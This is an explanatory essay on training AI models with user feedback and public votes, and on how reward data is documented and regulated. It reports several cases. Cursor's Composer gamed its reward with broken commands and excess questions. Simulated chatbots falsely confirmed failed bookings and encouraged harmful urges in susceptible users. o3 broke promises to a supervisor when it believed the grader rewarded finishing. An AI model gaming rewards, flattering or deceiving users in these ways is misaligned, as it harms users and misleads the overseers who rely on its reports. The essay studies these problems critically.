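Commissioned data might not solve this. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with more potential for harm. Like users, annotators who judge one exchange at a time have trouble seeing what it will lead to.

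Sycophancy has persisted since the GPT-4o update. In figures that Anthropic published in 2026, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A Stanford study described by Gubailovsky in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that almost half of language models' known weaknesses disappeared within 16 months on average, while three had grown, including the tendency to agree with users. Neither finding identifies the cause. Models can learn to agree with people from annotators' ratings or ordinary text, as well as from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

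### Cursor's coding model and its two loopholes

Programmers' reactions are a more demanding test of a model, because code has to work. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, that can read files, run commands and edit code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on what users do after it responds. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from conversations with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day.

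In A/B tests, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest but useful. Like OpenAI's A/B tests, these tests measured the sort of behaviour that the reward is built from. Still, an edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because bad code tends to cause problems that lead people to remove it.

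The first loophole came from missing data. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by writing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A model can learn to produce broken commands even when its developers discard those examples from training. The likely explanation is that training made ordinary failed attempts less probable. The probabilities of everything the model might write must add up to 100%, so something else had to become more probable, and training never made broken commands less probable. If a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and success scores 1 point while failure scores −1, its average reward is −0.6. That is worse than the zero a discarded example effectively receives. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping these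 examples and counting them as failures.

The second loophole was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer learned that it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. Some questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward did not shift back towards editing when Composer asked too many. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

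Meta's reward models had the opposite fault. They undervalued clarifying questions because users didn't give those questions a thumbs-up, while Cursor's reward didn't penalize them. Both companies treated the lack of a reaction as information, and the direction of the error depended on whether no reaction scored lower or higher than the alternatives. A general rule such as "encourage more questions" would have helped Meta but made Cursor's problem worse.

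### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempt to cheat shows developers a problem to fix.

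That argument depends on the reward capturing exactly what users want, which is the point in dispute. If it did, there would be nothing to exploit. Cursor's own examples also give the argument limited support. The broken commands may well have annoyed users, but the company was discarding the examples that contained them. It caught the excessive questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, and the reward alone would have let the editing rate keep falling.

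The argument is stronger as a claim about what the company can learn than about what the reward measures. Real use exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, after automated evaluations had missed it. That helps only if someone looks at evidence outside the reward and is willing to change the reward. Users must also be able to see the fault and must dislike it. Programmers notice code that crashes, but they may keep an edit with an undiscovered security hole for months.

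Williams and colleagues simulated a chatbot that tried to book travel or tickets with a tool that always returned an error, which the user could not see. A second language model played the user and gave feedback. Users who were told about the error tended to give bad feedback, and after training on this feedback the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually discover the failure, but only after their positive feedback had entered the training data.

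The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned a less obvious way to avoid bad feedback. It talked people out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

A chatbot can learn harmful behavior even when only a few users reward it. In another of these simulations, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as using drugs. Most gave good feedback only to sound advice, but 2% were easily influenced and gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged their urges. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give proper advice to everyone else.

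A model can learn this behavior even if most users would react badly to it, because it can infer from the conversation which users are susceptible. Encouraging everyone would lose reward from 98% of users, but encouraging only the susceptible ones gains reward from both groups. A model trained on annotators' ratings has less opportunity to do this, since it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Users describe themselves in the conversation, and the model can use that information to exploit them as well as to adapt to them.

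Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding conventional safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when that data made up to three quarters of the total. But it improved scores on the safety tests, which could lead a developer to think the problem had gone.

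The results show what behavior training can produce if some users reward harm, but they don't measure how many users do. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and acknowledge that one of their four scenarios, in which people take harmful advice and then enjoy the outcome, is unrealistic. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the central mechanism requires only that a minority of users react differently and that their messages reveal this, and both conditions are plausible among hundreds of millions of users.

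### Models that side with the grader

In these cases, the model learned particular tricks. Training might also teach a more general habit of working out what the *grader* (the process that scores the model's answers) will reward. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that shares its developers' aims, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants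 honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

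The model's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward, especially late in training. Its beliefs about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late in training. The late version looks more trustworthy than the early one in the honesty condition, where its rate was 9%, compared with 24% for the early version.

The researchers found the same trend with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more responsive to the grader. Beliefs about the grader shifted the choices of one open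 model, gpt-oss-120b, by 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat and by 86 points afterwards.

The method has some weaknesses. Just reading so many documents about honesty changed the models' behaviour, and the early version broke its promise less often than before in both conditions. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain the large gap in the late version, because both versions went through the same procedure.

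If the finding holds more widely, training in more varied environments will be a less effective remedy than usual. It worked for the agent that kept gathering shields because that agent's reward was correct. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns a high reward in every environment, so adding more environments may never penalise this habit. The experiment did not involve thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or other user reactions, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But a model with this habit, if trained on such ratings, would have an incentive to tell users what they want to hear, even if it had learned that its developers prefer candour.

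## Can public votes serve as reward data?

Companies store thumbs-up ratings of their chatbots in their own logs, but anyone can download large collections of votes from public websites. On forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, readers vote on replies that other people wrote. On "arena" sites, visitors compare replies from two AI models, and the site uses their votes to rank the models. Developers have used both kinds of vote to train reward models.

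### How votes become a preference pair

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, but a forum thread contains many replies, each with its own score, so developers have to build the pairs. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford did this for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from baking to law.

In one of them, somebody on a cooking forum wanted to take ten pounds of raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds, and had found tweezers too slow. The pair consists of these two replies:

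| Reply | Posted on 13 November 2021 (UTC) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An enzyme used on citrus fruit might separate the seeds | 16:48:32 | 340 |
| Raspberry juice leaves a bright stain that fades within weeks | 16:48:30 | 166 |

A Reddit score is upvotes minus downvotes, plus one. The enzyme reply has the higher score, so SHP labels it the better one. The label is only a 1 or a 0, so it would have been the same if the enzyme reply had led by 340 to 339.

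The label looks right in this case, but the reply about stains earned 166 points without answering the question, at least as the question appears in the dataset. Readers probably found it charming. If it had been posted after a dull, correct answer with 100 points, the dataset would have labeled the stain reply as more helpful.

### Early replies and popular replies

Early replies collect more votes because more people see them, just as items at the top of a list collect more clicks. SHP's creators therefore keep a pair only if the higher-scoring reply appeared no earlier than the other. If the earlier reply has the higher score, they discard the pair, because its lead might come from exposure alone. (One line of their documentation states the rule backwards, but the rest of the page makes the intention clear.)

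The rule is sensible but crude. If the stain reply had won, the rule would have required the creators to discard the pair, although a two-second head start can hardly have mattered. The rule also doesn't remove the distortion caused by Reddit's public scores. A high score attracts further votes, so a late reply that gets a few quick votes can overtake a better one. The creators acknowledge this "herding effect" and warn that models trained on SHP may not work in settings where people vote independently.

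The dataset also contains less information than its number of pairs suggests. It draws on up to 50 comments from each post, which could yield as many as 1,225 pairs, though far fewer usually met all the conditions. Because the same comment appears in many pairs, a model can easily memorise comments.

Each forum also has its own standards. The creators report that a model trained on all 18 forums predicted the preferred reply 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on individual forums ranged from 65% to 80%. They caution that a model trained only on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. Moderators of the history forum expect answers to cite sources, but most commenters elsewhere cite none, so the preferred reply is not necessarily the more accurate one.

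### What forum votes taught Anthropic's models

Anthropic had tried forum votes earlier, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted to train preference models, another name for reward models, with less expensive human feedback, so they first trained the model on millions of public judgements and then on a small, purpose-made dataset.

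The public data consisted of 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs did not involve votes. Each contained a passage before and after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism, and the researchers labelled the restored version as better. For Reddit, they labelled the comment with more votes as better, and their published procedure does not correct for posting time.

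For Stack Exchange, they scored each answer as follows:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

Each extra point takes roughly twice as many votes. Answers with 6 and 10 votes both score 3, so they can't form a pair. If the asker accepted the one with 6 votes, its score rises to 4 and it counts as the better answer. This gives extra weight to the asker, the one reader who certainly needed the answer.

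The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, such as predicting which of two summaries trained workers had preferred, or which of several endings to a description made sense. The preliminary stage significantly improved accuracy when they fine-tuned on only 500 pairs, provided the model had more than about a billion parameters. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. This is good evidence that public judgements teach models something generally useful, since the final labels came from people who were not involved in the forums.

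Two further results show the limits of what the model learned in preliminary training. This training worked better when the researchers discarded the ranking and taught the model only that one text was "good" and the other "bad". The change raised accuracy by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model trained on a forum's detailed ranking had to unlearn it for the next task. They tested this idea with 676 artificial symbols in an arbitrary order. The more they scrambled the order used in preliminary training, the less the training helped, and beyond a certain point it was worse than none.

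The results also depended on the training method. Models that learned only to pick the preferred text had an advantage when the final dataset was very small, but eventually did worse than models that had skipped this stage. The stage helped consistently only when models also learned to reproduce the preferred text. Askell and colleagues suggest that models trained only on the choices had learned trivial cues, such as length. All these tests measured how well a model judged text, not how a chatbot trained on its judgements would behave.

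### Votes cast to rank chatbots

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, began in 2023 as a way to compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie, or against both. The site turns the votes into a public leaderboard.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reported about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the first three months, and made 33,000 of the conversations public. It contrasted this release with Meta's preference data for Llama 2, which had cost an estimated $8 million and was kept private. A later release by LMArena (2025) contains 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025.

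Another argument for public votes, besides their low cost, is that people vote on replies to prompts they wrote themselves, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* points out. They know what they wanted, whereas a paid annotator often has to guess what a stranger meant. Their prompts also cover subjects that a company might not think to commission. However, people who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so they can judge whether a reply is clear and relevant more easily than whether it is true.

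LMArena tells its visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". Training on votes creates a problem for the leaderboard, because a company can raise its model's rank by training it to please voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had not made this clear, and LMArena changed its policies. A high rank could therefore reflect skill at winning votes, which the model people later download may not share. The statement doesn't show that Meta had trained on Arena votes.

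### What the voters rewarded

A vote doesn't record why the voter preferred one reply, but *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer the reasons from many votes. The researchers converted each reply into a text embedding and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then broke these differences into 32 recurring features, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that also fitted pairs the model had not seen. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when both replies were the same length.

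They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding. The table gives some of the results for Arena, Reddit (from a later version of SHP) and HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from annotators' choices between a model's replies.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
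|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Makes a witty joke instead of giving advice | +3 |
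| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |

These are correlations, so voters may not have been responding to the features themselves, but a reward model will still learn the correlations. The features accounted for only about two thirds of what a conventional reward model could predict beyond chance, so they leave much of the voters' behaviour undescribed.

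The result for refusals is the most worrying. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply. Some visitors come to an arena to see what they can make a model do, and they see a reply that complies as a success. In other cases, a vote against a refusal can be a fair complaint about an overcautious model.

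The datasets also recorded opposite preferences. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the annotators of PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, disliked it. Developers often combine such datasets. Opposite preferences may then cancel out, or the reward model may learn to infer which community a prompt comes from and score replies by that community's preferences.

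Data collected specifically for training also had faults. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred direct advice to clarifying questions, which could teach a model to be overconfident. In Community Alignment, another commissioned dataset, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

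### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues then tested whether correcting the Arena votes would help. They trained a small reward model on the original data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which reward models pick the best of several answers. On safety questions, the model was right 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

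Swapping the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal won, raised accuracy on safety questions to 46.2%. Accuracy on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

It is encouraging that so few corrections had such a large effect, but the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers also had to decide for themselves that the voters were mistaken, since this could not be inferred from the votes. A developer who believed that adults should get whatever they ask for might have left the labels alone.

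When the researchers recalculated the leaderboard ratings with the same swap, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from half to about two thirds.

### Tracing one reward model to its sources

NVIDIA publishes enough about its Nemotron models for outsiders to trace some of these votes into a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the reward model for the language model of the same name. NVIDIA built it by training Qwen3-235B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, to compare two answers. The reward model writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

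NVIDIA trained the reward model with reinforcement learning as well, using recorded judgements from three sources. The model loses one point for each point its scores or ranking differ from the recorded ones, and 10 points if it gets the format wrong. For example, if the recorded scores for two answers are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model gives scores of 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, its reward is −2.

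| Source | Who or what chose the better answer | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Human annotators | Training reward models |
| Part of the Arena 140k release | Anonymous visitors to LMArena | Ranking chatbots |
| Synthetic safety data | NVIDIA's procedure for generating the answers | Teaching models to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones |

HelpSteer3 is designed data. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published in 2025, describes more than 40,000 annotated samples that cover science, coding and several languages.

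For the safety data, NVIDIA generated the better and worse answers separately, so no person had to compare them. For harmful prompts, the better answer was safe and the worse one was unsafe. NVIDIA obtained the unsafe answers either by using jailbreak templates or by asking directly and checking the output with a safety classifier. For harmless prompts, the worse answer was a needless refusal.

The Arena data needed more adaptation. NVIDIA kept only comparisons between models that it considered suitable for commercial use, presumably because some companies restrict what others may do with their models' output. Arena votes also don't include scores from 1 to 5, and NVIDIA doesn't explain in its account of the training how it derived them. A win could become 5 against 1 or 4 against 3, and the choice would affect how low the reward model scores the losing answer.

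The safety data and the Arena votes probably also conflict on harmful requests. If the votes in NVIDIA's selection resemble those that Movva and colleagues examined, some of them reward answers that the safety data marks as worse. The result would then depend on how many pairs each source contributes and how clearly each distinguishes between the answers in a pair.

The reward model's scores on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, rose steadily during training. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard, which uses another language model as the judge, compared with 57.8 for a similar Qwen model and 48.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These results show that a mixture containing public votes can support a competitive model, but not how much the votes contributed, because the models differed in many other ways and the reward model learned from all three sources together. The experiment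 by Askell and colleagues remains the better evidence that public judgements help on independent tests, although the judgements in that experiment only prepared a model for purpose-made data.

Arena votes may also be less useful for training than for ranking because they compare other developers' models. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Other models make different mistakes, so votes on their answers may contain little information about the mistakes of the model being trained.

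Even so, developers have used the same votes for more models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the mixture. NVIDIA's model card for *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026), a reward model that helped train the larger Nemotron 3 Super, lists HelpSteer3, Arena votes and "additional chat and safety preference data". It does not specify who made the additional data or how.

In June 2026 the company released another reward model, for Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA (2026) describes its preference data only as an updated version of an earlier public dataset, and says it plans to release the update. The reward model began as an early version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose training data include private collections from other companies. The documentation lists the models used to produce several datasets as "Unknown" or "Undisclosed". NVIDIA is unusually open, but outsiders can still only partly trace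 where its reward data came from. Lambert writes that for the latest AI models in general, even the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown.

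## What must developers record about where reward data came from?

*Provenance* is a record of who made the data, how and why, and what anyone has done to it since. Outsiders lack much of this information about commercial reward data. Developers can lack it too, because the people who train a model on button presses are often not the people who added the button to the product. Whoever added the button may have moved to other work by then.

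### A record for one signal

Suppose a company makes an AI assistant for office work and rewards it when users copy its text. The table shows an invented record for the copying signal.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why did the company first collect the data? | To decide whether to keep the copy button |
| Who acted, and what did they want? | Users who wanted the text elsewhere, whether to use it, check it or show a colleague a mistake; nobody asked them to judge it |
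| What created an entry? | A press of the copy button; since March, also the keyboard shortcut |
| What left no entry? | Copies made in the phone app; answers that users read and acted on without copying |
| What did the company change later? | It removed duplicates and labelled an answer 0 if it had no recorded copy within ten minutes |
| How much does the signal count in training? | 10% of the reward, up from 5% in June |

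The company originally wanted to know only whether people used the button, so it counted every press equally. When presses are used as a reward, a press by somebody who wants to show a colleague a mistake counts in favour of the mistake. The date of the change to keyboard shortcuts also matters, because recorded copies would have jumped in March, and a developer who didn't know why could have credited a new version of the model with the increase.

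The entry about phones could prevent a worse error. Suppose users copy 30% of both short and long answers on every device, but the log misses copies made on phones. If the log covers 1,000 short answers, 800 of them read on phones, and 1,000 long answers, 200 of them read on phones, it will contain 60 copies of short answers and 240 copies of long ones. The reward model will learn that people are four times as likely to copy a long answer, and the assistant will learn to write at length. Developers can't detect the error from the labels, since an answer that nobody copied and an answer copied on a phone both appear as 0. A developer who knows about the gap can leave out the phone users' answers, and the copying rate for both kinds is then 30%.

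A signal's weight alone can mislead about its influence on the reward. Suppose a quality score has 90% of the weight and a copying score has 10%. If the possible answers to a prompt differ by up to 0.1 points in quality and up to 2 points in copying, quality can change the reward by 0.09 and copying can change it by 0.2. Copying then has more than twice the influence despite its smaller weight. A useful record therefore includes how much each signal varies between answers to the same prompt. It also needs to cover changes to the other signals, because in the GPT-4o update several changes together weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check.

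### Datasheets and Reward Reports

Developers can use an existing format. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the one that accompanies an electronic component. The dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should and should not use it for.

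*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that this works best for data that stays the same. A deployed system changes the data it later learns from, so the paper proposes a document that describes what the system optimises and logs every change and the reason for it. The table matches both formats to the questions in the copying example.

| Needed information | Closest question in a datasheet | Closest question in a Reward Report |
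|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Why did you create the dataset? | What is the goal of the optimisation? |
| Who acted, and why | Who collected the data, and how did you pay them? | What biases might arise in measurement? |
| What created an entry | What mechanism collected the data? | How do you measure each part of the reward, and is the method consistent over time? |
| What left no entry | Is the sample representative, and is anything missing? | Could the data have sampling bias? |
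| Later changes | Did you clean, label or remove anything? | Do you reweight, filter or discard data? |
| Weight in training | None | How did you scale the parts of the reward? |

Neither format works well for data collected for one purpose and reused for another. The hospital's analysts could truthfully write in a datasheet that they had created their dataset to find sick patients, and the billing purpose would appear only if they mentioned it when describing how they got the data. *AI Data Development* (2025), a scorecard for dataset documentation, gives one point for a clearly stated purpose, none for a vague one and minus one if no purpose is stated, so the analysts would get the full point. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) is a little better because it has a field for the source behind each collection method, with "taken from other existing datasets" as an option, and separate fields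 for what the creators included and excluded. But patients who stayed at home would be missing from both the inclusion and exclusion fields.

Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets are not intended to track provenance or demonstrate construct validity, although a datasheet may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking. They also expect datasheets for data that changes very often to need different questions. The data behind Cursor's frequently updated coding model would fall into this category.

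Reward Reports are better suited to such systems. Developers must answer the question "Under what conditions are measurements valid and correct?", list the measures they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why. Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. They asked, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. The main omission is the user's motive, since a developer could complete every section without considering why people press the feedback button.

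The evidence that either format improves systems is weak. Gebru and colleagues report that researchers had published datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM had started pilots, which shows that people will use the format. They learned from product teams that people tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so they spread the questions through the document. Gilbert and colleagues offer worked examples. Neither group tested whether teams that use the documents choose better labels or build systems that serve users better.

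Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give many teams the same hospital data, give half of them a provenance record as well, and see how many in each group choose payments as the label for sickness. There is some reason to think the record would help, because Meta's researchers stopped rewarding reactions directly partly because they had worked out how users produced them. But the data scientists whom Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed often knew that their labels were imperfect and accepted this for the sake of cost or accuracy, and a record would not have removed those pressures.

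### Permission to reuse personal data

Developers also have a legal reason to record the original purpose. Under the *purpose limitation* rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

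If neither consent nor a suitable law covers the new use, the organisation must judge whether it is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists factors to consider:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, such as whether they concern health or criminal convictions
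- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption

None of these factors covers whether the data measure what the new user wants to know. A hospital could show that billing and care planning are related, encrypt its files and expect patients to benefit, and still train a model on payments that understate how ill some patients are. This harm is arguably a possible consequence for those patients, but the hospital would first have to know about it.

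The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, given the purposes of the processing, and requires inaccurate data to be erased or corrected. A payment record that shows the right amount contains nothing to correct, even if a lawyer might argue that a payment is an inaccurate record of sickness.

Organisations also need a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. The Article 29 Working Party, a former group of EU data protection authorities, concluded under pre-GDPR law that a new legal basis does not make an incompatible use lawful.

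The rules on the legal basis for using personal data may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amending the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). This position would let developers rely on legitimate interest, without asking for consent, to process personal data when they develop or operate AI (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many already do so, but lawyers have disputed whether this is lawful. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the text could still change. If it became law, companies would have firmer permission to train on their product logs, but they would still need separate evidence that the logs measure what users want.

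### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem of measurement. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Developers of high-risk systems must have data practices that cover the data's origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", and look for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs, as in the crime mapping feedback loop.

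The duty to state assumptions could make a difference because it corresponds to the measurement step that developers often skip when they adopt a column of data as the label. A hospital subject to Article 10 would have to write down that it was treating payments as a sign of sickness, and somebody might then object. The article does not specify how to test the assumption, but it requires data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, applies this requirement to labels too, so a regulator could challenge a bad proxy.

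According to the same recital, being open about the original purpose is meant to make it easier to comply with data protection law. That part of Article 10 is therefore mainly about whether developers may reuse the data. The duties on assumptions and relevance matter more for whether the data make a good label.

Developers of high-risk systems must also keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to cover what the system "is designed to optimise for", where the training data came from, how it was labelled, and why the performance measures are appropriate. The annex uses the word "datasheets". *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for this documentation because, it argues, no earlier tool covered the whole life of a system in the way the Act requires.

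None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the following dates:

| High-risk system | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, or are such products themselves, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Tools that predict individual offending are high-risk if the Act does not ban them, so a police force that already uses one could have until 2030 to document where its labels came from. A general office assistant or a social media feed is not normally high-risk, so Article 10 would not apply to its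 reward.

### Rules on disclosure

Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have separate duties under the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that these duties already apply and that the July amendments did not defer them. The Act's *Annex XI* requires providers to document what the model is designed to optimise for, where its training data came from, how they selected the data, and how they checked for unsuitable sources. Companies that signed the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code of practice, have also committed to keeping this documentation up to date.

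On a plain reading, Annex XI covers a reward for copying, but it doesn't explicitly require the provider to describe users' motives or missing records. Providers give this documentation to the authorities on request. The public gets less, because Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to publish only a summary of the content they used for training. That summary could show that a company had trained on users' conversations without showing that copying earned a reward, or how large the reward was.

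California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post documentation about their training data online since 1 January 2026. According to Jones Day's *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* (2025), the law covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022 and applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system.

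The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system. That wording seems broad enough to include reward data, but a company might describe its log simply as user interactions. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. An article from the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says a single summary of all the datasets would arguably defeat the law's purpose, since a bare list of sources need not show who supplied which dataset.

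### What developers disclose, and why they withhold the rest

In their public documentation of reward data, developers tend to answer only some of the questions in the copying example. OpenAI and Cursor described user reactions they reward but not the weight given to each. NVIDIA named only some of its sources, and Meta's researchers gave exact weights only for an experiment.

Developers have several reasons to limit what they disclose. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time and can create legal risk, including the accidental release of proprietary information. According to Ervin Cohen & Jessup's article, an earlier version of California's AB 2013 required a description of each dataset, but legislators softened this to a summary. The article interprets the change as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets can itself be a trade secret, which competitors could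 infer from too much detail.

The AI company xAI went further and challenged the law, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The company argued that the law threatened its trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague because it left terms such as "datasets" undefined. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to comply, which suggests that a company can meet the requirements without revealing sensitive details. This weakens the trade-secret argument, but it may also mean that the law requires too little to help anyone assess a reward.

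Companies could also worry that people will exploit a reward once they know how it works. This is reasonable for a social media feed, where authors gain from a higher ranking and already write posts to attract replies, though X publishes its weights anyway. The concern is less convincing for an office assistant, whose users gain little by copying text they don't want.

A company can record what its phone app fails to log without publishing that information. Secrecy can justify withholding the record from competitors, but it doesn't explain why a company would have no record at all. The company's own developers need that information first.

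## Can the error be found and corrected?

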